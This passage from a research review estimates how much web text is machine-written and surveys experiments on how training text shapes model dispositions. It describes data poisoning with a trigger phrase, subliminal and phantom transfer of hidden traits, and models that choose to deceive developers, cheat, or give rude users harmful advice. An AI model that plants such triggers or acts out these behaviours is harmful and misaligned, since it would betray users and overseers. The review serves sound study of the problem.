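Those collections are also getting old. The machine texts in RAID and in the multilingual benchmark come mostly from models from around 2023, and the newest models in EditLens date from 2025. None of the benchmarks used to estimate sensitivity includes text from a model released in 2026, although such models probably wrote some of the pages in the latest crawls. If the detector misses more of their text than it does of older models' text, the estimate is too low, and growth since 2025 may have been faster than estimated.

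The statistical model allows sensitivity and the false-positive rate to change only once, after 2021. Visokay and colleagues tried 16 other versions. In those that kept both this change and a trend in prevalence over time, the August 2026 estimate was between 22.3% and 24.2%. The version with no change in the error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

A small pilot allowed the error rates to drift gradually from crawl to crawl, and the latest estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on the amount of drift allowed. The data were not enough to tell whether this version or the reported one was better. A rise in flags after 2021 can come from more machine text or more false positives, and nothing in the later crawls distinguishes the two. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore much too narrow as a range of plausible values. It measures how precise the estimate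 would be if the error rates had changed only once.

### Why other studies report 10%, 35% or 50%

Other well-known estimates range from 10% to 50%, mainly because the studies count different things.

Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls, the last from July 2026, and classified them with the open Pangram model. In the July 2026 sample, the model flagged 10% of all pages as machine-generated, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew did not correct these figures for detector errors.

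Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. To measure new text, they took the oldest archived copy of each address. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran Pangram's commercial version 3 detector on that paragraph alone. The share of newly published sites that it classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted reached about 35% by mid-2025.

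Graphite, a search-marketing company, estimates what share of online articles are AI-generated. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes its first study, which used a detector called Surfer with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. An article counted as AI-generated if Surfer attributed half of it or less to a person. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite's second study covered 55,400 English-language URLs from Common Crawl and used the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that the share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed at about half since early 2025.

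| Study | What it counts | Latest date | AI-edited text included? | Corrected for both kinds of error? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English-language pages | July 2026 | Yes | No | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Yes | No | 35% |
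| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | May 2025 | Yes | No | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles and listicles | March 2026 | Only if mostly AI | No | 50% |

Much of the difference between the higher and lower figures arises because the higher ones cover only new pages, while the lower ones cover all pages. If a share n of a crawl's pages date from after ChatGPT's release, and a share q of those are machine-generated, the share for the whole crawl is n × q. Pew's two figures are consistent if 25% to 30% of the pages are new. This is only a rough check, because the pages with known dates are not a random sample.

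The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages is harder to explain, because both studies cover old and new pages and used the same detector. Correcting Pew's figure with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.725 raises it only to about 13%. The choice of pages and text probably matters more. Pew scored the whole body text, including menus, and did not exclude pages with little main text. If 58% of its pages met the 500-character rule and contained all the machine text, the corrected share among them would be about 22%.

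Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13–19% of all English-language captures if the main text were not extracted. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it. Pew also used a different cut-off, which may explain some of the remaining difference. In both studies, .com has the highest share, followed by .org, .edu and .gov.

The figures from Dolezal and colleagues and from Graphite also depend on the unit counted. Dolezal and colleagues sampled one address per site, so a site with one page counts as much as a site with 10,000. A page's first capture can come long after its publication, which would put some older human pages among those counted as new and lower the estimated machine-generated share. In their own tests of Pangram, Dolezal and colleagues used only 20 machine and 20 human texts per length range. Even with no errors among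 20 texts, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

Articles and listicles may be especially likely to be machine-written, because companies publish many of them to attract visitors from search engines. In traditional news, by contrast, an audit cited by Visokay and colleagues detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025.

Graphite's plateau and the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found can both be true. If half of all new articles are machine-generated, the machine share of all archived articles keeps rising towards half as new ones accumulate. But a constant share of new articles cannot by itself explain why overall growth sped up, because growth slows as the overall share approaches that constant. Other kinds of page, such as shop pages and company websites, may have caused the acceleration, or people may have begun to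 publish and rewrite pages faster.

### Scoring a corpus without classifying its pages

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose to measure contamination of a whole corpus directly, before anyone trains on it. Their method calculates three averages: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences become rarer down a frequency ranking, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then compares this set of averages, x, with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the same measures in text from before language models:

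$$\text{score}=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

A high score means that the corpus is unlike the older text. The score is appealing because the user needs neither labelled machine text nor knowledge of which model wrote it.

Myakala and colleagues have hardly tested the score on realistic text. In their main experiment, they built 36 corpora of 20 documents each by mixing a few human-written sentences with repetitive templates that they had also written themselves. The score ranked these corpora well by their share of template text, with a rank correlation of 0.930, where 1 is perfect. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.969, but a measure of vocabulary should detect repetitive templates, and no language model wrote any of the "synthetic" text in this test.

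Another experiment did use text from four small language models, the largest with about 135 million parameters. The AUROC for distinguishing 12 human documents from 12 generated ones ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, but the experiment did not test the scoring of whole corpora. A third experiment measured false positive rates on legal, clinical and other specialised writing. The rates were close to the 5% target, but templates produced most of the supposedly human text.

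Myakala and colleagues acknowledge these limits and have not compared their score with the obvious alternative of running Binoculars on every document and averaging the results. Their method also takes a lot of computation. On one processor core, the three language models needed 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens, though graphics processors would be much faster.

To convert even a well-tested score of this kind into a share, a researcher would need corpora with known shares of similar machine text, which would again require labelled examples. The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to machine writing. According to Visokay and colleagues, pages of 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54% of usable pages between 2019 and 2026. A shift like that, or a change in topics, could change the averages by itself. SynthSentry may be useful as a warning that a corpus has changed, but nobody has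 yet shown that it can measure machine text in a real crawl.

### Documents, authors and filters

An accurate estimate of the machine-generated share does not identify the machine-generated documents or describe what they contain. Dolezal and colleagues found that the sites Pangram classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites. The difference may reflect how models write, or people may use them mostly for cheerful kinds of text, such as advertising. Two corpora with the same share of machine text could differ greatly in tone and subject, so models trained on them could learn different things.

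None of these studies estimated which models wrote the text. ChatGPT could have written most of the 24%, and Claude very little. A researcher trying to explain why Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude would need the share for each developer's models. The same correction can estimate these shares if a classifier can name the developer and the researcher knows how often it mistakes each developer's text for another's or for human writing. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but not for other developers' models. The researcher would also need its error rates on web pages and on older models, because the corrected share for a rarely used model could easily be smaller than the error in the correction.

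The share of text matters for training, and it also differs from the share of pages because longer pages are more often machine-generated. About 28% of the words would be on machine-generated or AI-edited pages, compared with 24% of the pages, if the three length groups that Visokay and colleagues used averaged 100, 220 and 1,000 words and human and machine pages within each group were equally long. But people wrote some of the words on the edited pages, so the share written by models would be lower.

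Finally, developers train on filtered text. If filters keep a share kₘ of machine pages and kₕ of human pages, the prevalence in the training corpus becomes

$$\pi'=\frac{\pi k_m}{\pi k_m+(1-\pi)k_h}$$

A crawl that is 24% machine-generated would yield a corpus that is 39% machine-generated if machine pages passed filtering twice as often as human ones, and 14% if they passed half as often. A corpus that combines crawls from many years would have a lower machine-generated share than its newest crawl, because the older crawls contain hardly any machine text. Penedo and colleagues tracked words typical of ChatGPT in FineWeb, which shows a trend but not a share.

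A researcher could measure how filtering changes the machine-generated share of a public corpus by running a detector on the text before and after filtering. Each measurement would need its own false-positive rate, because filtering also changes which human-written pages remain. Filtered pages from before 2022 could supply the rate for the filtered text.

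## Training experiments: how machine-written text changes a model's dispositions

Researchers can study what a model learns from machine-written text by training otherwise identical models with and without it and comparing their behaviour. They supply the text themselves, so they don't have to guess who or what wrote it.

Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. A few change the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from filtered crawls. Archived web pages reach a model mostly through pretraining, so fine-tuning results are only indirect evidence of how those pages affect it.

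### Traits carried by lists of numbers

The best-known effect of this kind is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

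The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose "rank" limits how many independent ways it can change the model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student model named cats in 87% of its answers when they used the lowest-rank add-on, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights.

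Feng and colleagues showed that subliminal learning is not an artefact of LoRA, although Nief and colleagues had concluded from similar results that it was. When Feng and colleagues trained all the student's weights on 500,000 lists, the student also picked up a strong preference. Repeating a small set of lists was much less effective than using new ones. They suggest that a model can memorise a few lists, but that with many different lists, adopting the teacher's bias becomes the simpler way to fit them all. Whatever the explanation, the same documents can have a large effect in one developer's training run and almost none in another's.

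A test can also miss the effect if it omits or changes the opening instruction used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% with an instruction that called it Qwen.

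Evidence on more complicated traits is mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method produced a meaningful change in only one of four models, and that it failed to pass on the opinion that AI is superior to humans. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired a better ability to count letters, a hidden triggered behaviour and a tendency to cheat on tasks, but that the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students may also pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's, so a researcher who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss a change.

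### When the teacher is a different model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through number lists when teacher and student came from different base models. Their theoretical explanation relies on both models starting from the same weights, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change v. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

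$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\mathsf T}Jv,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves the student somewhat in the same direction, even if the prompts have nothing to do with cats. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights, because its J is different.

Transfer may still occur without a guarantee. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. They trained students on number lists from teachers biased toward a particular animal, and control students on lists from unbiased teachers. The table shows how many students gave their teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

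| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

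Transfer between different models is possible but usually much weaker. Exceptions include a 61-point increase between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language.

Web text comes from many models, and a developer who pretrains a new model starts from random weights that none of them shares. Under these conditions, signals like those in the number lists would probably be weak, and signals from models with different traits might partly cancel out. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used a realistic crawl. The shared-base condition is more likely to hold when someone fine-tunes an open model on pages that the same model wrote. It probably does not hold for Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that sometimes called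 itself Claude, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights. If K3 learned the name from Claude's text, it more likely did so through recognisable words or style than through a signal of this kind.

Ordinary prose can carry a preference between unrelated models more easily than number lists can. In experiments on "phantom transfer", which Feng and colleagues describe and partly repeat, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. Researchers removed answers that mentioned the country, using fixed rules and a model told what to look for. Student models from other families still acquired the preference from the remaining answers. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the meaning of those answers, which people and models could often detect but the filter had missed. Phantom transfer may therefore work differently from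 transfer through number lists.

A model can pick up a trait even from text that no model wrote. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with existing pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They measure how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" raises a model's preference for the better answer, then train a student model only on the pairs with the largest increase. The pairs can come from human forums such as Stack Exchange, in which case even a perfect detector would find no machine-written text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that these effects carry over to different student models. Its automated search also recovered prompts reflecting the hidden trait from the selected pairs alone, which suggests that tracing may be possible.

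### Stories about human characters

*Story Imprinting* (2026) used documents that resemble web pages much more than number lists do. A language model wrote 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help and no AI appears. In 100 of them (1.7%), the person asking becomes insulting and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. In the others, both people remain polite and the advice is good.

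After fine-tuning on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time, and the original model 0.3%. The test conversations covered new situations, including medicine and home safety, so the model had not simply memorised passages but had learned to treat rude users the way the helper in the stories treated rude people.

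In a second experiment, the stories conveyed the trait only through narration. A character always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. Two other models screened the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated the preference outright. They then trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on the remaining stories and had it choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional-support tasks. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after training on characters who liked them, 16% after characters who disliked them, and 43% after neutral narration. The model trained on characters who liked spreadsheets also showed a stronger preference for logic puzzles, which did not appear in training. A keyword search for opinions about spreadsheets would have missed the body language, though a careful reader could have noticed it.

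The choice of character also mattered. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 4,000 stories about helpful characters with one odd habit and 4,000 about dismissive characters with another. The model adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of tests and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%, apparently because the helpful characters resembled the assistant the model already played.

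These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than about fine-tuning. In most experiments, each story appeared as a chatbot's answer to a request, and the dataset contained only stories. Some simple triggered habits persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations, but the effect of similar characters was substantially weaker when the mixture was more like pretraining data.

The experiments also do not compare machine-written stories with human-written ones, so they cannot show whether machine authorship contributed to the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared human-written web documents with machine-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same content. Only the machine-written pairs reliably made models misbehave, but they differed from the documents in both format and authorship,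 so either could explain the result.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models on different mixes of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which is small by current standards but large for a controlled experiment. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which described well-behaved AI systems for one model and misbehaving ones for the other.

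The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. They had written the added documents to match some of the scenarios and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chatbot training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched by the added documents | Scenarios held back |
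|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to new scenarios. There were about as many documents about misbehaving AI, but their effect was small and did not extend to new scenarios. Ordinary web text already contains many stories and articles about dangerous AI, so another 1% may have added little new information.

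This is the most direct evidence in this group that pretraining text can change a disposition, but it concerns what the text described. Tice and colleagues did not include a comparison set of human-written documents with the same content, and their filter removed both human and machine writing about AI, so the result cannot show that a model would behave differently if people had written the documents. They could also afford only one training run per condition, and their test, a choice between two written options, is a simple substitute for real behaviour.

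Timing also mattered. Adding documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base-model training took about a tenth as many documents as adding them throughout. After identical chatbot training, the model that received them late chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that received them throughout. A researcher who knew only how many such documents a developer had used would still not know when they entered training, which may matter nearly as much.

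### Why share and influence can differ

In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that a roughly constant number of documents, rather than a constant percentage of the corpus, was enough to teach models one simple kind of behaviour. They planted documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so that a particular phrase would make the models produce nonsense. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

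According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. At the study's standard 20 tokens per parameter, the same documents would have made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens. The number of documents, rather than their share of the training tokens, predicted success.

The planted phrase was unusual, so little or nothing else in the corpus would have taught the model a different response to it. Adding 250 pages of flattery would probably have much less effect, because flattery and its alternatives already appear in millions of documents. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

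The difference between share and influence is easier to see when both are written out. Let C be the corpus, S a group of documents in it, and D(C) a measure of the disposition in a model trained on C. Then

$$\text{share}=\frac{|S|}{|C|},\qquad \text{influence}=D(C)-D(C\setminus S)$$

Measuring share requires only a count, while measuring influence requires training a second model without S. Influence also depends on what the documents contain, what else is in the corpus and how the developer trains the model. The results below involve different behaviours and stages of training, so they are not directly comparable, but they show that share and influence are only loosely related.

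| Supplied text | Share of that stage's data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 planted documents, largest model | 0.00016% of tokens | The phrase triggered nonsense |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | About 1% of tokens | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI | About 1% of tokens | Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% |
| Sabotage stories | 1.7% of stories | Harmful advice to rude users rose from 0.9% to 16% |
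| Lists from a cat-loving teacher, all weights trained | 100% | 3% of answers named cats |
| The same number of lists, smallest LoRA add-on | 100% | 87% of answers named cats |

The wording of training text can affect a model's dispositions even when the subject stays the same. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned small models on sets of 100 short passages about animals. A one-billion-parameter model became more favourable to animal welfare after training on passages with explicit moral vocabulary than after training on neutral passages about the same scenes. Hedged wording had the opposite effect. Most of the favourable effects were weaker in a model seven times larger, and some were no longer statistically clear. Rewriting a web page may therefore change both its detector score and its influence on a model later trained on it.

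The documents that influence a model's dispositions could be a tiny part of those flagged in a crawl. If 24% of an average crawl were machine-generated, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.725 would correctly flag roughly 280 million pages. If only 250 of those had caused a disposition, they would be about one in a million of the correct flags. A researcher might not recognize them by reading, because a pattern in numbers, a character's posture or the choice of which text to include may carry the trait.

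### How later training weakens or hides the effect

The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot can preserve, reverse or conceal the effects of its pretraining documents. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same chatbot training, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model that had received documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. The model pretrained with extra documents about misbehaving AI had done worse than the ordinary one before chatbot training, but did better afterward. A researcher who saw only the finished chatbots could have concluded that documents about misbehaving AI made a model safer.

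Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later examples override earlier documents. They continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about following a fictional trading charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which obeying the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This rate fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) instead favoured profit over the charter.

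Changing the type of later training also weakened the effect. With another model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when the researchers fine-tuned it on example answers, but by 8% when they used reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results) without letting it reason first. Baines and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot training brief and caution that their methods may not match those of leading AI companies.

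The earlier documents still affected GLM-4.5-Air's answers in ordinary conversation, however. Answers from the version with the 2% of conflicting examples still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as answers from the version without them. These answers alone would have suggested that the charter documents still governed the model's behaviour, even though its trading decisions suggested that they had little effect. An experiment that removes documents from a corpus therefore needs to test the finished model's actions as well as its statements about itself, and to repeat the same later training each time.

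## Attribution studies: from a disposition back to documents

Training-data attribution starts with a finished model's behavior and ranks documents by how much they may have contributed to it, whereas a training experiment starts with known documents and measures their effect on a model. The main attribution methods need different kinds of access, and a high rank means something different in each.

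| Method | Needs the model's weights? | Needs the training corpus? | What a high rank means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | Yes | By estimate, the model would behave differently without the document |
| Text matching | No | Yes | The document shares wording with the model's output |
| Retrieval by internal activations | Yes | No, another corpus can stand in | The document activates a part of the model linked to the behaviour |

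Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call attribution "largely unsolved" in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, partly because few outsiders have the corpus.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developer removed one document and trained again. Nobody can retrain a model once for each of a billion documents, so the method works from the finished model. The researcher first expresses the behaviour as a number, usually the loss on a chosen answer q, which measures how surprising the model finds that answer. They then compute the gradient of this loss, which shows how it would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. They do the same for a training document d and combine the two:

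$$\text{change in }L(q)\text{ without }d\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla L(q)^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

Here n is the number of training documents, and H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. The part of the formula from H⁻¹ onwards, divided by n, estimates how the weights would shift without d. For example, if the "model" were the average of 100 numbers, and one of them were 10 above that average, the formula would predict that removing this number lowers the average by 0.1, while the true figure is 0.101. For a language model, a positive result means the answer would become less likely without d.

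The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with a language model. The Hessian is also too large to compute, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Researchers therefore use approximations such as K-FAC, which builds the Hessian from much smaller matrices for each layer, or leave the Hessian out and compare gradients.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such approximations find the right text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, they measured what share of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those removed from the other model's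 data. For the larger models, the best approximation reached 86% on one grammatical pattern but only 30% on another, and at most 35% on facts.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn when to write "himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. The published figures imply that the model still knew roughly three in five of the facts it had learned when the researchers removed the sentences they thought had taught it those facts. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have guessed from other clues. Either way, a researcher might not be able to trace a fact to a single document or even to one obvious group of documents.

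Documents are harder to trace when many of them teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, an approximate attribution method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

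The evidence in each document lay in a few tokens, but the standard methods averaged over every token. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, even if they state the fact. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Web text has the same kind of repetition, since many sites publish reworded versions of one article. Removing any single version might have no effect, even if the model learned something from the whole group.

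### Influence scores for a disposition

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied influence functions to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to varied test questions were misaligned. To turn this disposition into a number, they had another model score the answers, then gave good and bad answers opposite weights in the gradient.

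The influence scores were tested by retraining the model with some of the examples removed. Removing a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate, whereas removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40% of answers and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore contained information about the disposition, but removing the highest-scoring examples did not eliminate it.

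In a mixture of good and bad advice, a harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by the classifier. The "harmful" label was therefore no substitute for a measure of influence, and a label of machine authorship, however accurate, would have the same limitation.

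The rankings also depended on the model. The rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model, but between different models it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice and sometimes negative on career and education advice. An outsider who lacks a model's weights therefore cannot rely on scores from another model. Paulo and colleagues also could not establish what made some examples more influential than others.

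### Matching text with OLMoTrace and infini-gram

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster method. The tool looks for exact pieces of a model's answer in the training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Its index, infini-gram, sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

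For each position in an answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It drops runs contained in longer ones and keeps those whose words are jointly the rarest, about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if more match, and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds.

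The tool is this fast because it does not estimate influence. Liu and colleagues warn that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer. The model may have learned the same phrase from documents that the tool did not sample, or produced it without having memorised any document.

Exact matching also fails when someone changes the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that in longer pieces of code, renaming the variables broke the matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Rewriting a chatbot's answer before publishing it would probably have a similar effect.

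Most dispositions have no fixed wording to search for. A model can flatter in many ways, and a list of numbers can carry a preference without containing any phrase that reveals it. One exception is a model's tendency to introduce itself by another model's name. Anyone with access to Kimi K3's training data could search it for sentences in which a chatbot calls itself Claude.

### From internal features to web pages

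Vetter and colleagues used a model's internal activations to ask which kinds of web text lie behind emergent misalignment. They relied on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice about the same subjects. Between 17% and 35% of the answers from the harmful versions were misaligned, and almost none from the others. For each feature i, they compared its average activation on the same test questions:

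$$\Delta_i=\text{average activation}_i(\text{harmful version})-\text{average activation}_i(\text{good version})$$

From the features that rose most, the researchers picked 126 whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and similar themes, and strengthened each one in a well-behaved model. A fifth of them caused misaligned but coherent answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it made 62% of answers misaligned, more than the harmful fine-tuning had. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, and weakening some of the selected ones made misaligned models behave much better. This is good evidence that the features control the behaviour.

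To find documents, Vetter and colleagues next took one million pages, spread equally over 24 topics, from the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3, a public training corpus. For 23 of the features, they ranked every page by the feature's average activation over the page's tokens. The top pages included profiles of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic opinion posts. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 pages strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking had found relevant text.

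They then tested whether such pages could cause misalignment. For each of three features, they took the top 50,000 pages and had language models score each page for quality and harmful content and write a question to match it. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs for each feature. In one version, GPT-4o-mini only tidied the page, keeping its content and tone. In another, it wrote a new question and answer based on the page. They repeated both procedures with random pages. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 pairs at the highest learning rate tested.

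| Fine-tuning text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random pages | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs based on retrieved pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The retrieved pages did not reliably cause misalignment in any of the three models tested. Even the best result, shown here, was a small increase in misalignment, and a third of the answers made little sense. The synthetic pairs had a clearer effect, though a much smaller one than the original harmful advice. They also worked across models. With pairs based on the pages retrieved for Gemma 3, up to 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned.

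Machine phrasing and the question-and-answer format cannot explain the whole effect, because the pairs based on random pages had both. Across two Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with retrieved pages as with random ones (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). Each result comes from a single training run and eight test questions, so the true uncertainty is larger. The retrieved pages had also been selected for harmful content, which the random pages apparently had not. That selection, rather than the ranking by activations, may explain part of the difference.

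Vetter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The companies behind the four models have not released their training data, so Dolma 3 is only a proxy, and the retrieved pages may never have been in the real corpora. Even if they were, the link between page and feature is only a correlation, because a page that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the synthetic pairs' format from the effect of their machine phrasing. Separating the two would require human-written answers in the same format.

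The result is also hard to use as evidence about machine authorship. The paper calls the web pages human-written but does not report a check of who wrote them, and recent crawls contain a good deal of machine text. GPT-4o-mini had also revised the tidied pages, but the unrevised pages were even less effective at causing coherent misalignment, so the tidying cannot explain the weak effect.

Finally, the method is slow. Scanning the million pages took up to eight days for Gemma 3. At that speed, an average crawl of 1.59 billion usable pages would take about 35 years.

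### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that represent a text's meaning, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and had every method score the same 1,000 documents for each combination.

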